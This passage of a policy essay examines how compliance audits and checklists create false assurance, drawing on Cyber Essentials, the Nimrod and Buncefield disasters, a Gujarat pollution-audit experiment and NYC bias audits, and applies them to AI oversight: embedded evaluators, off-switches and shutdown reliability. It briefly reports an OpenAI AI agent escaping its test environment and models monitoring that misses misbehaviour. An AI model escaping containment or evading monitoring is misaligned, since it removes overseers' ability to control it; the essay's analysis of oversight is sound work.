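The researchers favoured the most serious problems when choosing which ones to have checked, so the experts' agreement doesn't give a reliable error rate for all 148. The electricity expert, who had helped write many of the grid standards, said that other standards in the series filled some of the gaps.

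Many of the problems were omissions. The IRS rules, for example, didn't tell technicians to check a backup before restoring it, so an organisation recovering from an attack could reinstall the attacker's software. Two of the PCI DSS checks gave companies a reason to do less. These checks applied only to companies that had wireless scanning or automated monitoring, so a company could avoid failing them by not installing those tools. The researchers rated this a low risk.

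Fines had a similar effect on the electric grid, where the maximum is $1 million a day. The electricity expert said that most operators didn't want a separate machine to collect their security records, partly because attackers could target it and partly because it was another device that could bring a fine. Operators could also face fines for faults they found and reported themselves. This account directly describes how a mandate can crowd out voluntary security work by making extra precautions more expensive, but it comes from one expert and includes no figures for how much work operators gave up.

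Audits also take up skilled people's time. New York City's cyber agency spent about four months preparing for an IRS inspection, which occupied its compliance team and several technicians. Another organisation in the study had assigned 10% of its workforce to compliance alone. Some of that work improves security, so these figures are only an upper limit on the work the audits displaced.

A later survey suggests that most organisations do more than the standards require. Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues (2022), in *Above and Beyond*, questioned 40 security professionals in essential services such as health care and finance. Only ten thought compliance was enough for basic security, and 37 said their organisations had added protections they believed the rules didn't require, such as two-factor authentication and searches for intruders already inside the network.

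That is evidence against widespread false assurance, at least among security staff. It is weaker evidence against crowding out, because these organisations might have done even more without the audits. The researchers also recruited people through personal contacts and referrals, which may have skewed the sample towards conscientious employers.

### Hospitals that bought the same tools

A larger study, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), tried to separate organisations that use their security tools from those that merely own them. It followed U.S. hospitals from 2005 to 2013, as the number with complete data grew from 3,998 to 5,882, and matched the hospitals to 938 data breaches. It measured each hospital's security investment by counting technologies such as encryption, firewalls and fingerprint scanners, roughly as a checklist would.

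Researchers expected hospitals with more security technologies to have fewer breaches, but those hospitals had slightly more. The researchers suggested that well-publicised security might attract hackers or signal that a hospital has more worth stealing. Better tools may also detect breaches that other hospitals miss.

Angst and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort the hospitals into two groups by how their risk of a breach changed over time. The risk levelled off after 2006 in one group but kept rising in the other, and rose faster in that group's hospitals with more security technologies. Each extra technology added about 6% a year to the growth in the odds of a breach. The researchers called the first group substantive adopters, which build security into their daily work, and the second symbolic adopters, which have the tools mainly for show.

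Hospitals in the second group tended to be older, smaller, for-profit or religious, and part of smaller chains, with less advanced computer systems. Teaching hospitals were more likely to be in the first group, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

The study's labels rest on the pattern of breaches and on a theory about which hospitals adopt things for show. Nobody visited the hospitals to see how they used their tools, so the study can't independently prove that symbolic adoption caused the breaches. A small, older hospital might have more breaches because it has fewer specialists. The study also counted a breach at a chain against every hospital in the chain, which helps explain why it found 515 hospitals with breaches between 2005 and 2010 when another study found 234.

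The model's estimates also suggest that the second group, the symbolic adopters, was small. By 2013, the estimated yearly risk of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher in that group than in the first group. Only 2.1% of all the hospitals had a breach that year, so if the estimate is right, symbolic adopters made up at most about 6% of hospitals.

### Cyber Essentials

The best evidence in favour of a security checklist comes from Cyber Essentials, a scheme backed by the British government. It certifies organisations that have five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user accounts and protection against malicious software. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire about its own systems. A stricter version, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds a technical test by an outsider.

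According to the *Cyber Essentials brochure* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the scheme's designers chose to focus on one threat, an attack from the internet with publicly known tools. People suggested many more controls, and the designers asked whether each would make a tangible difference against that threat. They kept to five controls, partly because every addition would have made the scheme harder and more expensive to follow.

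The NCSC says organisations with Cyber Essentials certification are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance, based on data from the provider of the free insurance that comes with a certificate. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) gives an earlier figure of 80%, from a comparison with organisations that had the same policy but no certificate. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the UK cybersecurity minister presented the 92% figure as proof that the scheme works.

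Careful organisations may simply be more likely to apply. In early 2024 just over 31,000 organisations had a certificate, fewer than 1% of those eligible, according to The Record. In a survey for the government, certified organisations rated their concern about an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those that had never had a certificate, Computer Weekly reported. More worried organisations probably take other precautions too, although certification could also have caused some of the worry.

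Self-selection would have to be very strong to explain the whole difference. Suppose a group of uncertified firms makes 100 claims and an equal number of certified firms makes 8. If the certified firms were already more careful and would have made only 50 claims without the scheme, the controls still cut claims by 84%, from 50 to 8. For carefulness to explain the whole difference, the certified firms would have to have been more than 12 times safer than the others before adopting any of the controls.

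Firms that received a free insurance policy with their certificate may also be less likely to claim than firms that chose and paid for one, because they might not remember they have it.

A British wealth manager asked more than 2,800 partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and saw about 80% fewer security incidents, according to the NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs*. Because the wealth manager asked the firms to certify, self-selection is less of a problem in this case. But without a comparison group, the fall could also reflect other improvements that the wealth manager or its partners made at the time.

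Cyber Essentials therefore probably prevents many common attacks. These figures do not measure whether certified firms dropped other precautions, but if they did, the harm was too small to cancel the benefit. Insurance claims are a poor guide to rare and skilful attacks, though, because such attacks are too few to change the total much.

### A list of controls for AI companies

A regulator could write a similar list for environment hardening at AI companies, including two-factor logins, software updates and a machine inventory. The British evidence suggests that a short list like this would help against ordinary intruders. But Cyber Essentials is designed for attackers outside the network who use known tools. An AI agent that gets out of a test environment, as OpenAI's did, starts inside the company's network and may find unpublished weaknesses.

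The systems a rule covers would matter as much as the measures it requires. A rule might protect only the computers that store a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and leave out the test environments, much as PCI DSS left out Target's billing system. The card council's working group told Stevens and colleagues that the next version of PCI DSS would cover a company's whole network, so a standards body can correct such a mistake once someone points it out. An AI regulator could require the same breadth from the start.

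Inspectors could also test whether anyone responds to an alert by staging a harmless, unannounced escape attempt and timing how long staff take to stop it. Target had the right software in November 2013 but would probably have failed such a test.

The engineers who prepare for an audit may be the ones who would otherwise search for unknown ways out of the network. If an environment hardening team spent four months of each year on an audit, as New York's staff did for a single inspection, the audit would crowd out a third of the team's time for that search.

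A shorter list of required controls would leave the security team more time to look for faults. The regulator could also waive fines for faults that companies find and report themselves, so that looking for them doesn't become a liability. Each control could also lapse after a fixed period unless the regulator renewed it based on current evidence. Under a two-year limit, supporters of password expiry would have had to respond to the findings of Zhang and colleagues by about 2012.

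## What auditors check and who pays them

A list of controls covers only the dangers its writers thought of. The usual alternative is the safety case, which requires a firm to find its own hazards. That duty can also become a formality, as the loss of a British military aircraft shows.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft, XV230, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan when leaking fuel ignited on an exposed hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the government's inquiry into the loss and later recalled the cause in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017).

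The Nimrod already had a safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that the defence company BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team drew it up, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* notes that the work took four years.

A safety case lists the hazards, the risk of each, and what keeps it under control. BAE Systems left 40% of the Nimrod's hazards "open", meaning unfinished, and 30% "unclassified", meaning without a risk rating. One hazard, H73, was a catastrophic fire around the duct that carried the hot pipe. It was both open and unclassified, according to the review's findings in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Nobody had properly assessed the danger that destroyed the aircraft, even though the safety case listed it.

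At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the ministry's team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had completed the task. QinetiQ then signed off the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Someone without much expertise could have caught the problem by counting the open hazards, two-fifths of which lacked a conclusion.

Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his finding that the safety case became a paperwork and "tick-box" exercise. He found similar faults in a significant proportion of the ministry's other safety cases. They were too long, used obscure language, buried the major hazards among minor ones, and often came from outside consultants.

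This was hollow compliance. People wrote a bad safety case because they were already complacent, whereas in the usual account of false assurance, a reassuring safety case makes them complacent. A long record without a disaster is poor evidence of safety. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* points out that by this standard the space shuttle Challenger and the Piper Alpha oil platform would have counted as safe the day before each was destroyed. An AI developer who argued that a new model was safe because earlier ones had caused no serious harm would make the same mistake with a much shorter record.

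The inquiry doesn't show that the paperwork crowded out better work. The engineers might have spent those four years inspecting fuel pipes, but people who believed the aircraft was safe had little reason to do so. One bad safety case also doesn't discredit the method. Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, and he said in a statement that December that the ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

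### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

QinetiQ's failure shows that an independent checker may not actually check. The best evidence on what would make one do so comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a two-year test of a pollution audit reform in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Starting in 1996, Gujarat required a yearly audit of factories with a high potential to pollute. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the state's pollution control board. The rules required audit teams to have scientific degrees and to renew their certification every two years. No audit firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and the board could strike off an auditor who filed false reports.

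Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480 at the time), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the board on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

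- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

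Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of factories under the old system. Their auditors had reported that 93% met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that only 41% did. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the limit, where a false figure attracts little attention.

| Result | Old system | New system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Particle readings that auditors placed at 75–100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
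| Particle readings that the colleges found in that range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants that auditors reported as within the limit, beyond the share the colleges found | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when they worked under the new rules. Honest auditors replacing dishonest ones therefore can't explain the drop in false reports.

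Pollution also fell. When the researchers measured it again about six months after the last audits, the average reading was 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories in the new system than at those in the old one. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary from one factory to another.) Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and there was no clear change in air pollution. Part of the estimated difference comes from a few extremely dirty factories in the old system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

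The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Factories far above the limits cut their pollution, while those slightly above them mostly didn't. This matches how the board punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports therefore put the worst polluters at serious risk of punishment. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the factories at least once.

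The experiment tested the reforms as a package, so it can't show which had the most effect, but some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus and the rechecks each helped. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus began, and auditors became more accurate even at factories under the old system once someone had rechecked their work there. The researchers tentatively put the benefit at $7,300 per factory and the cost at $1,300. They warned that over a longer period the colleges might start colluding with the auditors.

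### What would work for AI

Random assignment and pooled payment can be used even when the subject of an audit is harder to measure than pollution. An AI developer that can't choose its evaluator can't shop for a lenient one. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026).

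Auditor assignment would need some adjustment for AI companies, because learning how one works takes much longer than sampling wastewater. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they first have to learn how a client operates. AI also has far fewer evaluators to draw from than Gujarat's trial, which began with 42 audit firms.

Rechecking is harder to transfer. Two engineers can sample the same outlet ten days apart and expect similar results, so a large gap suggests that one of them erred. A regulator could similarly repeat a timed shutdown of a model or a scan of a company's network. But two capable interpretability teams could study the same model and disagree in good faith about what it was computing, and nobody has a reference reading to settle the question.

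An accuracy bonus could then make things worse. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, if a regulator paid AI evaluators for accuracy in the tests it could repeat, the evaluators would time shutdowns carefully and spend less effort on interpretability. Gujarat's auditors also had an unmeasured task, which was to recommend pollution controls. The experiment did not measure whether that advice got better or worse.

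The small number of leading AI developers also makes random rechecks less likely to catch an auditor who falsifies reports. Suppose a regulator rechecks each audit with a probability of one in five. An auditor who falsifies ten reports has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of escaping every recheck. An evaluator who works for two AI developers and falsifies both reports has a 64% chance (0.8²). An AI regulator would need to recheck a much larger share of audits, perhaps all of them.

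The regulator would also need the power to act on what the auditors found. Gujarat's factories would have had little reason to change, even with more honest audits, if the board had never punished anyone.

### New York's bias audits

New York City already requires audits of some AI tools, though for discrimination in hiring rather than catastrophic risk. The city began enforcing Local Law 144 of 2021 on 5 July 2023, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ*. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must engage an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

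The auditor works out how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity. If it selects 50% of men and 40% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40 divided by 50, or 0.8. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer that publishes a low ratio has still complied. The law also does not require the audit to cover age or disability.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that student investigators checked 391 employers in the law's first months and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice for candidates. Those figures don't reveal how many employers broke the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies. When an outsider finds no audit, the employer might be breaking the law, might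 not use such a tool, or might have decided that the rules don't cover its tool.

Nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8, a common rule-of-thumb cutoff in U.S. discrimination cases. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's reviewers hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. They also relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's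 staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right department.

The comparison is useful because both sets of reviewers had the same documents. As with Gujarat's rechecks, repeating the inspection showed that the first one was weak, although here the regulator had carried it out. Seventeen problems among 32 companies can't be read as an error rate for all employers, since these companies had at least published something, and some of the problems may have been minor.

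The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has since gained a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, more money and staff, and a new research division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's plans for AI emphasise enforcing existing laws. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect workers. Repeating the Comptroller's comparison would be a good way to check whether the reviews have improved.

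There is little evidence from New York on crowding out. An employer that pays for the required audit might skip a wider check that would have covered age or disability, but neither the students nor the Comptroller measured this. So few audits have been published that the law probably hasn't diverted much money from other work.

### California's two levels of audit

California's Senate Bill 813 creates two kinds of standard in an attempt to avoid the narrowness of New York's law. Governor Newsom had signed it by 23 September 2026, according to *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026). The details below come from the version before an Assembly committee in July.

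A new state commission would write both minimum compliance standards and advanced safety standards. Auditors would use the first to check whether an AI system meets the requirements of state law, and the second to check whether it substantially exceeds them. To apply the advanced standards, an auditor would have to qualify as an "independent verification organization" by showing that it could identify foreseeable risks and judge whether the safeguards against them were good enough.

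That second task resembles reviewing a safety case, and it leaves room for interpretability and capability limits. But the scheme is voluntary, and a company is not liable merely for missing a standard. A company that can advertise the minimum certificate may see little reason to pay for a harder assessment that it might fail. How many companies seek the advanced certificate will depend on whether customers, insurers and courts care about the difference.

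The July version had no central pool, so companies would presumably hire and pay their own auditors, as Gujarat's factories did. The state could suspend an auditor's registration over a conflict of interest or a serious misstatement in a report. Gujarat's board could also bar auditors, but that threat alone did not make them report honestly. Random rechecks would make California's threat more credible.

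The California Chamber of Commerce argued that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to set standards for every use of AI. In a letter about a companion bill on registering auditors, the Chamber and three technology trade groups described the supply of AI auditors as "virtually non-existent". These groups had an interest in avoiding audits, but a shortage of competent auditors is a real danger. If the few available auditors spend their time certifying minimum compliance, they can't also do advanced assessments, and the mandate would crowd out harder safety work.

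Illinois's SB 315, which was awaiting the governor's signature when the California committee met, would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor could see all material reasonably necessary for the audit and would report on the developer's internal controls and compliance with the law. State officials could read the full report, and the public would get a summary. Such an audit can establish whether a developer has followed its own safety plan, but not necessarily whether the plan was good. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have licensed verifiers judge whether the plan was adequate.

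### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have given outsiders access without a law requiring it. METR, a non-profit, helped investigate OpenAI's July incident. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

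Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks. But those examiners work for a regulator that sends them whether or not the bank wants them, while Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. METR's usual policy has been to take no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. METR still depends on the company for access, and an evaluator that has built its work around that access has a reason to avoid offending the company.

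OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The agreed scope may matter more than the redactions, because readers can see where a report was redacted but may never learn which questions the evaluator agreed not to ask. In the Hugging Face investigation, for example, the scope kept METR and Redwood Research from checking OpenAI's safeguards.

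| Arrangement | Who pays | Who sets the scope | Who controls what the public sees | Can the auditor go beyond a required list? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York's bias audits | The employer | City law and rules | The employer publishes a summary | The law doesn't require it |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer | State law | The developer publishes a summary; officials can read the full report | Partly, by examining internal controls |
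| California's SB 813 (July version) | Presumably the company | The commission, through its standards | No rule on redaction | Yes, if the company seeks an advanced assessment |
| METR at Anthropic | METR usually takes no fee | Anthropic, by granting broad access | METR, subject to narrow redactions | Yes; no law sets a list |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Unclear | OpenAI and each assessor | The assessors, subject to redactions and requests for delay | Only within the agreed scope |

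To guard against excessive redaction, the law Anthropic proposed in June would have an evaluator see a company's unredacted risk report and say publicly whether the redactions were appropriate. A similar rule could require evaluators to publish the limits of their scope, including any topic the company refused to let them examine.

Embedded evaluators may also grow too close to the people they evaluate. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same audit firms became much more honest when the incentives changed. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each factory, and an evaluator who works alongside a company's staff for months will form stronger ties. Rotating evaluators periodically would help,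 but it would remove people who have learned how the company works.

In September, Newsom's advisers were considering whether to require embedded evaluators at leading AI companies, alongside the state's shutdown proposals. Such a law could prevent companies from choosing their own evaluators, pay for the work through a levy on all developers, and reserve part of each evaluator's time for questions that are on no official list. Without that reserved time, a required shutdown test could crowd out harder work by evaluators, just as it might for developers.

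Evaluators with this much access could also collect the evidence missing from most of the earlier cases. They could record how many people do each kind of safety work each year, and ask reassigned engineers what they worked on before. A company would find it harder to hide a change by relabelling work, because the evaluators would see the work itself.

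## Emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants

An auditor can confirm that an off-switch works without knowing how much safety it adds. Engineers in the chemical industry quantify that added safety, and their rules limit how large the number can be. Feldgoise and colleagues compare AI off-switches to the emergency shutdown systems in refineries and chemical plants, so this method is a possible model for AI regulators.

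### The parts of a shutdown system

Suppose a tank is filling with petrol. A sensor measures the level, and a logic unit, often a small computer, compares the reading with a limit. If the level reaches the limit, a valve, which engineers call the final element, stops the flow. If any of these parts fails, the tank overflows. The blowout preventer on an oil well is the final element of such a system.

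The main standard for these systems is IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It isn't a law, and national rules take precedence over it. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009) reproduces the 2003 edition, which a 2016 edition replaced. IEC 61511 treats everything from the sensor to the valve as one shutdown function and rates it by its probability of failure on demand.

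Engineers estimate the probability that each part will fail in an emergency and add the results, as *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) explains. If the sensor fails in 0.4% of emergencies, the logic unit in 0.1% and the valve in 0.5%, the shutdown function fails in about 1%. IEC 61508 sorts shutdown functions into four levels.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in the accident rate |
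| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

The standard limits the level a company can claim. The control system that runs a plant from day to day gets credit for less than a tenfold reduction in risk unless the company builds it to the standard. Companies should avoid relying on a level 4 function where they reasonably can, because its performance is hard to achieve and maintain. Under the standard, they should consider adding other layers of protection or making the process itself safer, such as by storing less of a dangerous chemical. Making the process safer in this way is roughly like limiting an AI model's capabilities.

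### Working out what else a plant needs

Layer-of-protection analysis estimates how much protection a plant needs beyond its shutdown system. Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once in ten years, and the company wants no more than one accident in 100,000 years. Its shutdown system fails once in 100 demands. With that system alone, the yearly accident rate is

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001

or one accident in 1,000 years. The other layers must reduce the rate by a further factor of 100. A relief valve and an alarm that prompts an operator to act would be enough if each failed once in ten demands and nothing caused them to fail together.

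The calculation gives a company a reason to exaggerate how reliable its shutdown system is. If the company claims that the system fails once in 1,000 demands, the other layers need to reduce the risk by only a further factor of ten. An inflated claim for one device therefore makes the plant appear to need less protection elsewhere, which is similar to the checkbox effect. The standard limits how much credit a company can claim, which leaves less room for exaggeration.

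AIChE's *Guidelines for Enabling Conditions and Conditional Modifiers in Layers of Protection Analysis* (2013) describes the results as order-of-magnitude estimates, so the true accident rate could be several times higher than a calculated rate of one in 100,000 years.

### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities works only if the layers fail independently. Two alarms that read the same gauge count as one layer against a fault in that gauge, because neither will sound if it sticks at a normal reading. Even a small chance of a shared failure can add more to the total risk than all other causes combined.

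Let *c* be the chance that a shared cause disables two layers at once, and let *p* and *q* be their separate chances of failing otherwise. The chance that both fail is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × *p* × *q*

If two protection layers each fail independently once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000. If a shared cause also disables both once in 1,000 demands, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection of particle accelerators, recommends giving layers different sensors, technologies or power supplies to make shared failures less likely.

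Parts of a shutdown system appear to fail from a shared cause more often than engineers have assumed. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. Of 279 dangerous hidden failures in shutdown valves, 68 belonged to an event in which several valves failed for the same reason. The study recommended that calculations treat 12% of valve failures as shared, up from the 5% in a standard handbook.

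For two valves that each fail once in 100 demands, this change raises the chance that both fail from 6 to 13 in 10,000. Earlier figures came mostly from expert judgement and the nuclear industry, so the field data are an improvement. But the rate of shared failures varied greatly between installations, and some installations had none for certain kinds of equipment.

Companies also still build safety systems with obvious shared causes of failure. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, investigated a petrol overflow from a unit that recovers fuel vapour. According to HSE's *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), the overflow protection and the emergency shutdown both depended on the ordinary control system, and the overflow protection failed when that system did.

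### Testing for hidden faults

A valve that has rusted open looks normal until someone tries to close it. The longer a company waits between tests, the longer such a fault can remain hidden. If hidden faults occur at a steady rate, a fault has on average existed for half the time between tests when someone finds it. This gives a useful approximation:

average probability of failure ≈ hidden failures per year × years between tests ÷ 2

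At 0.02 hidden failures a year, yearly testing gives an average probability of failure on demand of 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.01. Testing every five years gives 0.05. In the reactor example, the longer interval would raise the accident rate with the shutdown system alone from one in 1,000 years to one in 200, and the other layers would have to reduce that rate by a factor of 500. Both probabilities fall within level 1, so a certificate that gave only the level would not show the fivefold difference. With no tests at all, the chance that the device had failed by the end of its twentieth year would be about one in three.

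The formula assumes that each test detects every fault and leaves the device in working order. At one British fuel depot, the tests left a crucial switch disabled.

### The Buncefield explosion

On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire with petrol. The gauge that displayed the tank's level in the control room was not working, and neither was the separate high-level switch that should have shut the incoming valves automatically.

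The regulators, HSE and the Environment Agency, published their account, *Buncefield*, in 2011, after the criminal trials. They published it jointly as the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Competent Authority.

The gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m., so its reading stopped rising while the tank continued to fill. All three of its alarms depended on that reading, so none sounded. Petrol began spilling from the roof at 5:37, and a vapour cloud spread to about 360 metres across. The cloud exploded just after 6:01, when more than 250,000 litres of petrol had escaped. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it happened early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days.

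The switch had a test lever. Raising the lever set off the alarm circuit, and returning it to horizontal put the switch back into service. Lowering it disabled the switch, because that position was for detecting low levels in other tanks. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, didn't fit it, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering. After tests, staff left the lever down or free to fall. The manufacturer later added a pin that stops the lever from dropping.

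The control-room screen also showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it. To stop the pipeline that was filling Tank 912, a supervisor would have had to telephone another terminal or use a control on a neighbouring site. On paper, the tank also had three alarms and an automatic switch, but one stuck gauge kept the alarms from sounding and a loose lever disabled the switch.

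This is one of the clearest cases of hollow compliance, although the law was broad. It required the depot's operator to take all measures necessary to prevent a major accident, and the operator was convicted of failing to do so. The operator also had to submit a safety report, but a contractor wrote it, the operator's board never scrutinised it, and parts described what the company hoped to do instead of what happened on site. Auditors checked whether safety systems existed, but not whether anyone used them or they worked.

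The regulators concluded that mistakes by the switch's manufacturer, installer and users had created "a false sense of security". The gauge was unreliable and the switch was disabled, and each fault made the depot more dependent on the other device. But one supervisor asked for a backup switch because the gauges were becoming unreliable, and supervisors sometimes used an alarm clock to remind them that a tank was nearly full.

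Nothing in the account suggests that the switch took money or staff from other safety work. The gauge had stuck 14 times in the three months or so before the explosion, and nobody found out why. The amount of fuel passing through the site had quadrupled since the late 1960s, and some supervisors worked 84 hours in a week. The trial judge said the prosecution hadn't made cost cutting a major part of its case, and he put more weight on slackness, inefficiency and complacency. Five companies had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

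In May 2008, two years before the criminal case ended, the COMAH Competent Authority's draft standard *Safety Integrity for Overfill Prevention Systems for Bulk Fuel Storage Tanks* (2008) proposed requiring automatic overfill protection on large petrol tanks. It also set a minimum reliability for the protection, safety integrity level 1, and required it to be physically and electrically separate from the gauge. An AI regulator could similarly require an off-switch and set a reliability target for everything needed to make it work.

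### How well the calculations predict failures

Norway's offshore safety regulator, Havtil, collects test results from oil and gas platforms and compares them with the industry's own norms. Its figures help check the assumptions about individual parts. The long-run averages in the table start in 2005 for most equipment and in 2007 for riser valves, which can close the pipe between the seabed and a platform.

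| Part | Industry norm for failed tests | Failed in 2025 | Long-run average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire detectors | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Gas detectors | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Riser valves (closing) | 1.0% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Safety valves inside wells | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.5% |

The detectors did much better than the norm, while riser valves failed to close about twice as often as the norm. That difference is serious for a company relying on the norm, though the two failure rates are of the same order of magnitude. The averages give each platform equal weight, however many tests it ran. They also come from planned tests, and closing a valve in a test may be easier than closing one in a fire.

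The same report contains a possible sign of displacement. In 2025 the backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms nearly doubled, to its highest level since 2015, while the backlog for equipment critical to health, safety and the environment fell slightly. Companies may have maintained the equipment that regulators watch most closely and delayed work on the rest. This could also be sensible prioritising, and a 28% rise that year in hours spent on projects and modifications may explain much of the delay.

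Predictions for a whole plant are less reliable than predictions for one valve. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined 15 of the analyses that companies storing fuel in large tanks sent to HSE after Buncefield. The estimated rate of events that could start an overflow ranged from about 0.0002 a year at one site to 12 a year at another, a 50,000-fold difference. The sites differed, and the companies probably didn't all count the same things, but it is hard to believe the real rates differed so much.

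Many of the analyses failed to show that their layers were independent, often because the same gauge or computer appeared in more than one layer. Several claimed a probability of failure below 0.1 for systems that didn't meet IEC 61511, which the standard doesn't allow. Some counted the same advantage twice. For example, a company might assume that few workers would be near an explosion, then use that low number again to reduce the estimated chance of a death. Only one of the 15 analyses tested how much its result changed when an assumption changed.

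The method has some use despite these errors. Eleven of the analyses recommended a new or better shutdown system, and writing down the assumptions let outsiders find the mistakes. But a regulator that accepted the final numbers without checking them would have learned little about the danger.

### An AI off-switch as a shutdown function

For an AI developer, the sensor is whatever detects misbehaviour, including monitoring software and, potentially, interpretability tools. The decision logic is usually a group of people who judge whether an alert is serious. The final element is the off-switch, the part that the AI Kill Switch Act requires.

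Suppose monitoring misses half of all dangerous misbehaviour. When it does raise an alert, staff fail to act in time in 10% of cases, and when they act, the switch fails in 1%. The whole function works only if all three parts work, so its probability of failure is

1 − (0.5 × 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.5545

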